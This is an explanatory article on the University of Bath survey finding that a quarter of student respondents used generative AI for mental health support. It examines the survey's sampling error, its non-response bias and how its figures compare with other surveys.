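# The University of Bath survey on students' use of AI for mental health support

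## What is the Bath survey, and what counts as using AI for mental health support?

The University of Bath survey on AI and mental health support covered 2,020 students at one university in south-west England. Jeffrey Lambert, a health psychologist in Bath's Department for Health, led the study, which appeared in *JMIR Mental Health*, a peer-reviewed journal on digital technology in mental health care. One in four respondents reported using generative AI for help with their mental health in the previous six months. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech on request. Here it mostly means chatbots such as ChatGPT.

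The university announced the study on 23 November 2026 in *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026), and updated the page the next day. The announcement presents the result as raising urgent questions about safety, privacy and support. The safety worry is that a chatbot will give wrong information or reply badly to someone in crisis. The privacy question is what happens to the things students type, and the support question is what universities and health services owe to students who already use these tools. Lambert sees "enormous potential" for AI to make help easier to reach, but distinguishes that potential from what researchers know about the tools' safety and effectiveness.

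Press coverage began the same afternoon with Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). RexMolón's *IA y salud mental* followed on a Spanish science site on 24 November, and Waterman's *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (2026) appeared on 6 December in The Boar, the University of Warwick's student newspaper. The English-language headlines, including the university's own, use the phrase "one in four students", but the finding is about one in four respondents at Bath. Generalising from them to all students is less reliable than it looks because fewer than one in ten of the students invited took part.

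### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing a vast number of adjustable values. The program uses these values to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Developers set the numbers in two broad stages. First, the program guesses each next token in an enormous body of writing from books, websites and forums, and each poor guess leads to a small correction. Developers then use example conversations and ratings of the model's replies to make the kind of answer raters prefer more likely.

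Suppose a student tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam and cannot face telling their parents. The chatbot is likely to reply with something like "That sounds really hard", because people who confide such things in ordinary writing often get sympathy, and raters tend to prefer kind replies to curt ones. It can produce this reply without any information about the student beyond what is on the screen. It may also mention the parents again ten messages later, because the software feeds the earlier messages back into the model at each turn. Some products also keep notes between conversations, and all of this can make the student feel as though someone has been listening.

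Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use*, distinguish between finding a system human-like, finding its replies empathic, and trusting it. None of these judgements guarantees the next, but they tend to occur together. Among the 375 volunteers who completed the questionnaires, those who perceived more empathy also reported more trust. A survey that questions people once cannot show that the warm wording produced the trust, but the link is a reason to care about how replies sound. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that users may mistake displayed empathy for genuine responsibility.

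Responsibility is what a chatbot most clearly lacks. Its replies can contain good clinical information because its training text includes a great deal about psychology. But a counsellor has practised with real clients under supervision and has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming the client. Somebody may notice and ring if a client misses an appointment after a bad week, but usually nobody follows up when a student closes a chatbot window after a bad conversation.

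A therapist also sometimes has to disagree with a client. Yip, a researcher on a student survey that Fordham University describes, warns that AI is affirming and agreeable by design, whereas a human therapist can offer more challenging insights. An agreeable reply may be what someone wants after a bad day, but it is less obviously useful to a student who has decided that all their friends secretly dislike them.

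Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* distinguishes asking a chatbot from looking up symptoms online, which students have done for decades. Someone who visits a reputable website in a possible crisis reads material that an organisation has put its name to, whereas a chatbot composes a new reply for each person, possibly from unreliable material, and no one reads it before the student does. *Chatbots and student wellbeing* (2026), from Jisc, the body that provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, also stresses that these systems are not therapists and lack clinical validation.

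### General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built tools

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that can draft emails, explain statistics or respond to a message about loneliness. Its developer did not design or test it as a mental health treatment. Wysa, by contrast, was built for mental health support. Fan and colleagues describe Wysa and a similar product, Woebot, as systems that deliver structured support, such as self-help exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour), and that also monitor symptoms and refer users elsewhere when they need more help.

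*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for newer tools that run on generative AI, with three minimum conditions. First, the developer has further trained the underlying model to address mental health concerns. Second, the system has guardrails specific to mental health, and the developer evaluates it before release. Third, the training rewards replies for health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, rather than only for keeping users engaged or satisfied. Most of the paper's authors are from Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and Ash unsurprisingly meets the definition. The conditions are still helpful for questioning any app advertised for wellbeing.

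The two kinds can use much of the same technology. Jisc describes a chatbot from researchers at Keele University that offers psychological first aid, meaning immediate, basic support for someone in distress. It combines a system for detecting distress, which uses Google's language model BERT, with a GPT model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Such a tool is purpose-built because of the work its developers have done on top of the general model. The label describes what the developers meant the tool to do, but only trials can show whether it works.

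Students who talk about using AI for mental health support mostly mean general-purpose tools. Lambert's example is ChatGPT, and the University of Bath's advice page for students, *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support?*, names ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Many students already use such tools for other purposes. Tzotzoli's *Can AI chatbots help support your mental health?* cites a YouGov survey in which two thirds of UK university students used AI for study, with ChatGPT a common choice for explaining complex ideas and summarising material.

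Personal use can grow out of that. Times Higher Education's *Universities must respond to students' emotional reliance on AI* describes a 2025 MIT Media Lab study of an online community for people with AI partners. Most members had opened ChatGPT for homework or a work task, not to find a partner. Because the community consists of people who did form an attachment, the study can't tell us how often this happens, but it does show that a student can end up using AI as a mental health tool without looking for one.

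Companies can also withdraw purpose-built tools, as Slingshot AI did with Ash in the UK in January 2026. When Stamatis and colleagues asked former users where they had mainly turned for support since, the most common answer was general-purpose AI (104 of 384), followed closely by no support at all (100). Only about one in twenty people invited responded, and respondents had used Ash more than non-respondents, so the exact shares are unreliable.

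### What the phrase "mental health support" covers

According to the university's announcement, Bath students used AI to understand their mental health, for advice when distressed, and as a personal therapist or coach. Other surveys add venting, where the student wants to let something out and may not want an answer. Some invented examples give an idea of the range:

- Looking something up. A student whose heart raced and hands tingled during a lecture asks what a panic attack is and how long one lasts.
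- Asking for advice while upset. At one in the morning, after a row with a housemate, a student asks how to calm down and whether to move out.
- Venting. A student types six angry paragraphs about a dissertation supervisor, skims the reply and deletes the lot.
- Treating the chatbot as a therapist. Every Sunday evening a student returns to the same conversation, reports on the week and asks for something to work on before the next one.

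A question about any use in the past six months could count all four students alike, and would count the first even if they never did it again. A narrower definition gives a smaller number. Waterman reports that 8.6% of the Bath respondents viewed the AI as a personal therapist or coach, about a third of the headline share.

The careers research firm Cibyl divides these uses into narrower categories in its 2026 survey of UK students and recent graduates. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that, among those who used AI for their mental health, 22% used it to find clarity or work out steps through a difficult situation, and 19% to vent. Another 11% wanted coping strategies or help with stress, anxiety or low mood, and 10% wanted a responsive conversation partner. Smaller numbers tracked their moods or kept a kind of journal.

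Several of these are hard to tell apart from ordinary student life. The University of Surrey's *AI and Mental Health* suggests that AI can help someone put thoughts into words or prepare for an awkward conversation with a tutor. One respondent might count preparing for that conversation as using AI for mental health support, while another might not. Any survey that leaves respondents to interpret the phrase will therefore get somewhat inconsistent answers.

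The uses also differ in how serious a mistake can be. A student can check a wrong answer about panic attacks against the NHS website in a minute. An error in the Sunday conversations is harder to catch, because it may be a slant that builds up over weeks with nobody else there to notice. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* mentions one more use, asking a chatbot whether and how to seek help at all. A falsely reassuring reply could keep someone away from a doctor, even though the question looks like a request for information.

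The type of product also doesn't determine how someone is using it. University of Sussex's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* describes research on Wysa users, who commonly called the app a friend, companion or therapist, and occasionally a partner. People give these roles to purpose-built tools as well as to ChatGPT.

### Where a UK student can find human help

Most universities run a free counselling service, which usually offers students a limited number of sessions. Many also employ mental health advisers. According to Wonkhe's *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem*, advisers support students in emotional or psychological distress and remain a point of contact throughout their studies. Some students also have a specialist mental health mentor, usually funded by the government through Disabled Students' Allowances.

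Outside the university, the usual first step is to see a GP (family doctor), who can assess the problem, prescribe medication and refer people to specialist services. In England, adults with anxiety or depression can also refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which provides CBT and other psychological treatments for free. The charity Mind groups GPs, talking therapies and counselling together as "formal support", which surveys often compare with chatbots.

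Many students go to people they know first. In the Cibyl survey, as Wonkhe reports it, 47% had turned to friends, partners or colleagues and 40% to family. Fewer had turned to school or university medical teams (19%), chatbots (18%), or academic or teaching staff (16%). Lack of awareness is part of the problem for official services, as 17% of respondents did not know of any support from their university.

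Students who need urgent help can reach services other than chatbots at any hour. Bath and Warwick each offer their students a 24-hour support line. Anyone in the UK can call the Samaritans, a listening charity, free on 116 123, or text SHOUT to 85258. Calling NHS 111 and choosing option 2 reaches urgent mental health support. If someone is at immediate risk of harming themselves or another person, the University of Bath advises calling 999 or going to the nearest A&E, the hospital emergency department.

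## What did the survey find, and how far does the figure hold?

About 500 of the 2,020 students who answered the Bath survey had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Times Higher Education gives the share as 25.1%, but RexMolón gives the number of students as 503, which is 24.9% of 2,020. The difference is probably because a few students skipped the question. If about 2,004 answered it, 503 would be 25.1%.

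The 8.6% who viewed AI as a personal therapist or coach are a share of everyone surveyed, as are RexMolón's figures for the other uses. That makes about 174 students, or 35% of the 503 users. Wrongly reading the 8.6% as a share of users would give only 43 students.

The researchers found the highest use among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third of whom had used AI for support. Students with a declared disability were also more likely to have used it. Surveys generally measure wellbeing by scoring a short questionnaire about recent mood and functioning, and the score is not a diagnosis. The University of Bath's announcement gives neither the questionnaire nor the cut-off for "very low", so it is hard to judge how unwell these students were. The disability result may also overlap with the wellbeing result, because UK students can declare a long-term mental health condition as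 a disability.

This doesn't mean that most users had very low wellbeing. If, for example, 15% of respondents were in that group and 35% of the group used AI, those users would make up about 5% of all respondents and a fifth of all users. At that rate, the group would have to include more than a third of all respondents to account for half of the users.

### When the students answered

Lambert (2026) wrote in *From Single-Session Interventions to Scalable Mental Health Support* on 27 May that around one in four students in the group's recent survey work had reported using generative AI to support their mental health. This seems very likely to be the same survey. If so, the answers were about six months old or more when the university announced the study, and they cover a period reaching back into 2025, so students' habits may well have changed since then.

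The study may have drawn on Bath's Be Well Survey, which the university and its students' union run every autumn, though the announcement doesn't link the two. The University of Bath's *Promote the Be Well Survey to Students* gives the dates of the 2025 round as 20 October to 9 November and lists researchers among those who review the anonymised results. The study's total of 2,020 students is also close to the 1,989 who completed the 2023 round, according to the University of Bath's *Be Well at Bath booklet* (2024). But the University of Bath's *Be Well at Bath Annual Report 2024-25* describes a significant increase in response rates after that, so 2,020 would be lower than expected for 2025.

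The answer would affect what the six-month window means. A first-year student who filled in a survey in late October would mostly be describing the months before university. Any use in those months would still count towards the 25.1%, but it would be little evidence of how students cope with university life.

### Sampling error

Suppose that students' reasons for answering had nothing to do with AI or mental health. A different 2,020 students would still have given a slightly different percentage, simply by chance. This is sampling error. For a share *p* and a number of answers *n*, the usual 95% margin is:

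1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.251 and *n* = 2,020, the square root is about 0.0096 and the margin is 1.9 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 23.2% to 27.0%. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true figure.

The same formula gives a margin of about 1.2 points for the 8.6% who saw AI as a therapist or coach. Margins are wider for small groups. If 200 respondents had very low wellbeing, for example, a share of 35% among them would have a margin of 6.6 points. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce the difference from 25%, but it could easily produce a difference of three or four points between two groups of that size.

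The 1.9-point margin of error assumes that respondents were chosen at random, but students at Bath chose whether to take part. According to Waterman, the survey was open to all students, and only about one in eleven responded. Four times as many responses would halve the margin, and correcting for the sizeable share of the student population that responded would lower it to 1.8 points, but neither change would matter much without a random sample.

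### The students who did not answer

The University of Bath reports that the 2,020 respondents were 9.1% of those invited, which implies about 22,200 invitations. This is slightly more than the 21,452 enrolled students in the university's *Student population*, which uses figures for 2025/26, and the 21,685 in its *Student numbers 1 December 2024*. The December 2024 count leaves out students who had suspended their studies and some research students who were writing up their theses. A mailing list could easily include such people, so 22,200 is about what one would expect if the university invited every student.

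About 20,180 students therefore did not answer. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its size depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

true share = 0.091 × 25.1% + 0.909 × (share of users among non-respondents)

The respondents contribute 2.3 points to the total, and the rest comes from students the survey has no data on. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions about those students.

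| Share of non-respondents who used AI for support | Users among all 22,200 students | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 500 | 2.3% |
| 10% | about 2,500 | 11.4% |
| 20% | about 4,500 | 20.4% |
| 25.1% | about 5,600 | 25.1% |
| 35% | about 7,600 | 34.1% |
| 100% | about 20,700 | 93.2% |

Without any assumptions about the missing students, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3% to 93.2%. It is surely nowhere near either limit, but narrowing the range requires an assumption from outside the survey.

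One way to judge the rows in between is to work out how much response rates would have to differ between users and non-users. For the true share to be 11.4%, about 20% of users must have answered the survey, against 8% of everyone else. That difference is big, though not absurd if the invitation mentioned AI. For the true share to be 34.1%, about 7% of users must have answered, against 10% of non-users. The true share would be 20.4% if 11% of users and just under 9% of other students had answered, so a difference in response that nobody would notice is enough to make one in five look like one in four.

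That shift of nearly five points is more than twice the sampling margin. Non-response would shift the figure by no more than sampling error only if the share of users among the 20,180 students who did not respond were within about two points of the share among respondents. There is no particular reason to expect the two shares to be that close.

A higher response rate would have made these guesses about non-respondents matter less. The University of Bath's *Bath student satisfaction rises in National Student Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 71% of Bath's final-year undergraduates took part in that annual survey. If the AI survey had also reached 71% and still found 25.1%, assuming that between 10% and 35% of non-respondents were users would give a true share of 21% to 28%. At the actual response rate, the same assumption gives 11% to 34%.

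A low response rate does not necessarily make a figure wrong. If most students ignored the email because they had a deadline or a full inbox, 25.1% could be very close to the truth. But it could also be badly off, and there is no way to tell from the figure alone.

The count of 503 students is more reliable than the percentage because it requires no assumption about students who didn't respond. If the 503 answered truthfully, at least that many people at Bath had used AI for mental health support. The University of Bath's 2024 booklet records 2,034 students who used its wellbeing, mental health, therapeutic and duty services in 2023-24. Even the 11.4% figure in the table would mean that more students used AI for support than used those services. Asking a chatbot a single question takes much less than attending an appointment, so this comparison doesn't measure how much help either provides.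 But a university can decide whether to publish advice on chatbots without knowing whether the true share is 15% or 30%.

### Which way the bias may run

The figure is probably inflated because people are more willing to answer questions that seem to be about them, so students who had discussed their mood with a chatbot were more likely to respond. The size of the effect depends on how the invitation described the survey. An invitation that mentioned AI would attract chatbot users in particular, and perhaps some students who strongly object to AI, whereas one that mentioned only wellbeing would attract students interested in mental health, whether or not they used chatbots.

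Bath's publicity for its Be Well Survey suggests that the organisers have this problem in mind. The university asks staff to encourage everyone to take part, whatever their experience or knowledge of mental health. The university's *Take part in the Be Well Survey* says students are welcome even if they have never used its support services. A prize draw with a top prize of £500 also gives students with little to report some reason to spend 15 minutes on the form.

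Poor wellbeing could make students more likely to respond, because they are glad that somebody is asking, or less likely, because they have stopped opening university emails. The effect on the headline figure is probably smaller than it first appears. Suppose a quarter of respondents had very low wellbeing, and that 35% of them used AI, compared with 22% of other respondents. The overall share would be about 25%. If only 10% of all students at the university had very low wellbeing, correcting for their over-representation in the survey would lower the overall share to about 23%.

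A large error would therefore require AI users to be more or less willing to answer than other students in the same state of mind. Distressed students answering too often would not be enough. Interest in the topic could make AI users more willing to answer, and embarrassment could make them less willing.

Embarrassment also affects what people say once they have agreed to answer. Wonkhe reports that written comments about using AI for mental health were full of apology in the Cibyl survey of students and recent graduates. If one in five users among the Bath respondents had denied using AI this way, the true share of users among respondents would be 31%. The way a university collects answers may also discourage disclosure. Students log in to the Be Well Survey with their username and student number. The University of Bath promises anonymity unless an answer breaches its dignity and respect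 policy or raises concern about someone's health or wellbeing. That exception is reasonable, but a student who has confided something alarming to a chatbot might hesitate to mention it in the survey.

Reluctance can also keep people from taking a survey at all. According to the University of Bath's annual report, 77% of students in the 2024 Be Well Survey were willing to tell someone at the university if they began to have mental health problems. Students who would tell nobody seem unlikely to volunteer for a survey about their mental health, so the share of all students at the university who would tell someone is probably lower.

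The 25.1% figure seems somewhat more likely to be too high than too low, mainly because students with nothing to report have the least reason to answer. But this is a guess about motives, and users too embarrassed to report their use could bias the figure more in the other direction.

### The link with low wellbeing

The comparison between wellbeing groups is less vulnerable than the overall percentage to one kind of bias. If students with very low wellbeing were more likely to respond than others, they would be overrepresented in the survey, which could distort the overall percentage. The share of AI users in each wellbeing group would still be right if users and non-users within the group were equally likely to respond.

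The survey can show a false link between very low wellbeing and AI use if students with both are especially likely to answer. In a hypothetical university of 22,000 students, 2,000 have very low wellbeing, and exactly 20% of students use AI for support whatever their wellbeing, so the two are unrelated. Students with very low wellbeing who use AI find the survey especially relevant, and 18% of them answer it, compared with 9% of everyone else.

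- Among students with very low wellbeing, 72 of the 400 users answer and so do 144 of the 1,600 non-users. Users make up 33% of these respondents.
- Among the other students, 360 of the 4,000 users answer and so do 1,440 of the 16,000 non-users. Users make up 20%.

With 2,016 answers and a response rate of about 9%, the researchers would report that a third of the most distressed students used AI, compared with a fifth of the rest, even if that difference came entirely from who answered.

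Selection can also hide a real link between very low wellbeing and AI use. Suppose 40% of students with very low wellbeing use AI, compared with 20% of other students. Suppose also that very low wellbeing and AI use each make students more interested in the survey, so 12% of students with either or both respond, compared with 6% of those with neither. Among respondents, 40% of those with very low wellbeing would be AI users, compared with 33% of the rest, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to about seven.

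The first of these examples requires distressed users to be twice as likely to answer as everyone else, including distressed students who don't use AI and users who are doing fine. That is possible, but it is a fairly specific pattern. Wonkhe reports that use was also highest among people with low mental health in the Cibyl survey, which recruited from many universities. Cibyl's respondents also chose to take part, so a similar bias could affect both surveys, but their agreement makes it less likely that the link with wellbeing is peculiar to Bath. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

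Even if there is a real link between using AI and feeling bad, the Bath study can't show which came first, because it was a cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once. Students may turn to AI because they feel bad, they may feel worse after using it, or something else, such as isolation, may cause both.

### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers often try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. To do this, they need to know the make-up of the whole population. The University of Bath's student totals would work for this purpose. They show that 46% of students are women and 54% are men, and that 16,401 are undergraduates and 5,051 are postgraduates.

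Suppose, as an invented example, that 65% of respondents were women and 35% men, and that 28% of the women and 20% of the men used AI for support. The raw figure would be 25.2%. To match the university's mix of women and men, the researchers would count each woman's answer about 0.7 times and each man's about 1.5 times, which would lower the figure to 23.7%. They could do the same with year of study, nationality, disability or anything else on the university's records, as long as enough students in each category had answered.

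Weighting only works if the men who answered resemble the men who didn't, and likewise for every other category. If male AI users were especially keen to take part, counting each man who answered one and a half times would preserve the error or even enlarge it. No university records which students confide in chatbots, so researchers can't weight for the thing they are trying to measure. They can't weight for wellbeing either, unless they have a reliable figure from another source. It is unclear from the announcement whether Lambert's team weighted the 25.1% figure.

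The Cibyl survey is a real example of this. Its average score on the WHO-5, a five-question wellbeing questionnaire, rose from 50.9 in 2025 to 56.5 in 2026, and the share of respondents with low mental health fell from 23% to 17%. But as Wonkhe points out, the sample also changed a great deal between the two years. Graduates rose from 6% to 20% of respondents, full-time students fell from 86% to 64%, and people over 25 rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

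Wonkhe's Jim Dickinson then made a rough estimate by applying the 2025 survey's rates of low mental health for students, employed graduates and job-seekers to the 2026 mix of respondents. This gave about 23%, so the extra graduates could not explain the fall to 17%. He could not run the same check for age or full-time study because Cibyl had not broken down its wellbeing results by either. The apparent improvement might be genuine, or it might come from having older respondents. Anyone comparing the Bath survey with a later round would face the same difficulty and would need to know the make-up of both samples.

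### What the headlines added

The press coverage mostly includes the survey's limits somewhere, but the headlines and opening lines tend to drop them.

Times Higher Education opens with the claim that one in four students have used these tools in the past six months, and doesn't mention Bath until the next sentence. The present tense "use" in Waterman's headline suggests a habit, although students who had tried the tools only once were also counted. The sub-heading in Times Higher Education goes further and describes students who "rely on" the tools.

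Cedar News' *One in four Bath students turned to AI for mental health support* (2026) is more careful about place and gives the 9.1% response rate directly below the headline. Even so, "Bath students" is a much larger group than the students who responded. The full headline adds "especially when distressed", which conflates differences between students with changes in the same student over time. The researchers found that students with very low wellbeing were more likely than other students to have used AI. Finding out whether the same student uses it more on bad days than on good ones would take repeated measurements of the same people.

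The answers are also self-reports, and students had to remember six months of conversations. Some will have forgotten a brief exchange in the first month, while others may have included one from before the period began. Researchers could check the answers against chat records, but asking for those would probably put off many of the students they most wanted to hear from.

The results in the announcement cover who used AI and what for, but not whether students felt better or worse afterwards. The researchers warn about safety and privacy problems, but the University of Bath gives no figure for how many of the 503 users had come across any of them.

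### The planned national study

The researchers caution that the study took place at a single university and may not be representative of students across the UK. Men outnumber women at Bath, although most UK students are women. About a quarter of Bath's students come from outside the UK, and their habits may differ from those of home students.

Lambert's team is now expanding the work into a national study at several universities. According to the University of Bath, it will examine how students across the UK use AI for mental health support, the possible benefits and risks, and what these mean for support services. Lambert had already said the group wanted to understand how young people use existing AI systems, and whether researchers can help them do so more safely, rather than simply build another chatbot.

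Surveying more universities would show whether Bath is typical, but it would not solve the problem of a low response rate. If the national study collected 20,000 answers and again found 25.1%, its sampling margin of error would fall to about 0.6 percentage points. But if 9.1% of students responded and nothing were assumed about the rest, the figure for all students could still be anywhere from 2.3% to 93.2%.

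The team might get a better estimate of how many students use AI this way from a smaller survey. It could pick 1,000 students at random and use reminders, phone calls and payments to get half of them to answer. The sampling margin would be larger, at nearly four points. But if between 10% and 35% of the students who didn't answer used AI this way, the best estimate would lie between about 18% and 30%. That range is roughly half as wide as the one the same assumption gives for the Bath survey.

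## Why do other surveys give such different figures?

Other surveys' results range from about 3% to more than 50%, which makes them hard to use as a check on Bath's 25.1%. Most of that spread probably comes from how researchers worded the question and whom they asked, rather than from real differences in behaviour.

The lowest figure comes from the OxWell Student Survey, which University of Oxford researchers run in English schools and colleges. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 662 of 24,132 pupils, or 2.7%, had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed teenagers in England and Wales a few weeks later and got a far higher figure. Its *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports that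 a quarter had turned to AI chatbots for help. The charity published the questionnaire in a separate technical report, *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025). The highest figure in the table below, 37%, is from a poll of UK adults for Mental Health UK.

Three more surveys are American. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) reported on people aged 12 to 21 in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. A largely overlapping team repeated the survey later in 2025 and reported the results in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Ueda (2026) surveyed adults under 50 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, which appeared in *JMIR Mental Health*, as did the Bath study.

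| Survey | People | Recruitment | When they answered | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxWell (Okechukwu and colleagues) | 24,132 pupils in England, mostly 11–18 | Through schools, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool | February–May 2025 | Accessed "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" for mental health support | Past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 10,835 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Commercial online panels, with quotas | 16 May–2 July 2025 | Used "online or digital sources of advice or support", with "AI chatbots" as an option | None stated | 25% |
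| Mental Health UK | 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over | Sample from the polling company Censuswide | 27 October–3 November 2025 | Used an AI chatbot to support "their mental health or wellbeing" (press release's wording) | None stated | 37% |
| US youth, first survey (McBain and colleagues) | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Two panels built by random sampling of households | February–March 2025 | Sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% (22.2% at 18–21) |
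| US youth, follow-up (McBain and colleagues) | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | One of those two panels | November 2025 | Asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% (24.1% at 18–21) |
| US adults (Ueda) | 1,805 people aged 18–49 | Commercial online panel, with quotas | 24–27 October 2025 | Days using "GenAI tools or chatbots to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns" | Typical week | 35.3% on at least one day |
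| Bath | 2,020 students | Open invitation to all students | Probably autumn 2025 | Used generative AI for mental health support (announcement's wording) | Past six months | 25.1% |

Sampling error accounts for little of the difference between the surveys. Even the smallest has a margin of error of only two or three percentage points for its overall figure.

### Two surveys of teenagers in England

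The Youth Endowment Fund's figure is about nine times OxWell's, although the two surveys took place within a few months of each other. The surveys differ in several ways, but simple arithmetic rules out most of these differences as the main cause of the gap.

OxWell's pupils were younger, with an average age of 14, and more than half (56%) were in Key Stage 3 (roughly ages 11 to 14). Even if all 662 pupils who had used AI for support were among the older 44%, only about 6% of that older group would have used it.

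The time limit can't explain much either. OxWell covers the past year, while the Youth Endowment Fund's question has no time limit. For this difference alone to explain the gap between 2.7% and 25%, about nine in ten of the teenagers who had ever used AI for support would have to have stopped more than a year earlier, which is hard to believe of such a new habit.

A quarter of the 32,102 pupils who agreed to take part at the schools in the study stopped before reaching the OxWell question. More than 90% of those who stopped would have to be users to bring the overall share up to 25%.

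The remaining possible explanations are the wording and the setting. OxWell pupils chose from sources of mental health support that ranged from information websites to specialist services. The Youth Endowment Fund's question doesn't contain the words "mental health", but it follows several questions about mental health, so many teenagers would have read it that way. Still, someone who had asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend, or even which A-levels to take, could truthfully tick the box.

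Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that framing made their figure conservative. Many other researchers start with AI and list mental health among its uses, whereas OxWell starts with mental health support and lists AI among the sources. This explanation is sensible in general but works less well for this pair, because the Youth Endowment Fund also listed chatbots among sources of support. The missing words "mental health" seem more important here. OxWell's question may have picked up mainly pupils who already thought of themselves as looking for help, which would fit with the finding that 92% of its AI users had also got support elsewhere.

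OxWell pupils answered during the school day, while the Youth Endowment Fund's survey company, Savanta, used commercial panels, whose members usually get a small reward for each survey. Savanta reached 13- to 15-year-olds through their parents. Some people on such panels click through without reading, and Savanta removed 4,109 responses as unreliable, including 2,531 from people who kept choosing the same extreme answer. Any remaining careless answers would inflate the figures for uncommon behaviour. If 5% of the remaining respondents ticked boxes by tossing a coin, they would add about two percentage points to the total. That would nearly double a true figure of 2.7%, but it would take far more carelessness to produce 25%.

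Neither number is a good estimate of how many English teenagers use AI for their mental health. OxWell's figure probably leaves out pupils who tell a chatbot about their feelings without thinking of it as support, and the Youth Endowment Fund's probably includes some use of AI for advice about other things. Results from the first American survey, which took place at about the same time, imply that around 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had used AI when upset. The true English figure may well have been close to that, though this assumes that teenagers in the two countries behave alike.

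The Youth Endowment Fund's announcement, *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, gives the period as the past year, but the survey question doesn't mention that period. The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support* repeats this, gives the ages as 13 to 16 instead of 13 to 17, and extends the finding to teenagers across the UK. A reader comparing the news story with OxWell would think that both covered the same twelve months.

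### What counts as support

Different definitions can give very different figures from the same data. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a narrow definition, which required a real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. Under a broad definition, which included any mention of mental health, even in passing, 4.90% qualified, about 23 times as many. Human reviewers disagreed with the model on about a third of the conversations it labelled as mental health related. These percentages are shares of conversations, not of people, so they can't go in the table, but they make a ninefold gap between two surveys with different wording much less surprising.

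Ueda's survey shows a smaller gap between two questions answered by the same people. About 35% said they used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. When they chose up to three places they usually turned to for support, only 343 of the 1,805 (19%) picked generative AI tools and 111 (6%) picked mental health chatbots. Even if nobody picked both, the total is only 25%. Some people evidently use AI for mental health concerns without counting it among their main sources of help.

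The word used in the Mental Health UK poll, "wellbeing", is broader still and could easily include a chatbot's tips on sleep or on switching off after work. The 37% also combines regular and occasional users, and it includes people who used purpose-built tools such as Wysa. About two thirds of the users had used general-purpose chatbots, or roughly 24% of all adults. That 24% is the fairer figure to compare with OxWell's, because OxWell's question covered only general-purpose tools.

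In the first American youth survey, McBain and colleagues left the phrase "mental health" out of the main question because some respondents were only 12. They asked instead about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", which is such an everyday experience that a boy who complained to ChatGPT about losing a football match would count. The result was 13.1%, about half the Youth Endowment Fund's figure, although such broad wording might be expected to produce a very high one.

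### The period covered

For the same group and definition of use, the share of people who use AI weekly can't be larger than the share who have used it in the past year, which can't be larger than the share who have ever used it. In the American follow-up, McBain and colleagues found that 19.2% of young people had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these users, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 16.6% at least weekly, or about 8% and 3% of all young people. The same survey could therefore be reported as "one in five" or "one in thirty", depending on whether the headline counts everyone who has ever asked or only those who ask weekly.

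Across surveys, though, asking about a longer period doesn't always give a higher figure. Ueda's weekly figure of 35% is more than ten times the weekly figure from the American youth follow-up, which took place a month later. It is also more than double the yearly figure from a poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 16% of US adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year, according to WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*. Something other than the period must explain these differences, and part of it is probably age, since Ueda left out adults over 49 and KFF found more use among younger adults.

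The wording of Ueda's question may also have raised the result. Asking "on how many days" implies that the respondent does this at all. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a panic attack last month might choose one day instead of zero, because zero seems to deny that it happened. Two thirds of the users chose one or two days a week, where such rounding up would be most likely.

### Everyone, or only AI users

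People who use AI for mental health support make up a larger percentage of AI users than of the whole population. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available estimates, which ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own estimate was 27%, which includes companionship and wellbeing guidance as well as therapy-like conversations, according to eMHIC's summary of the review, also titled *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*.

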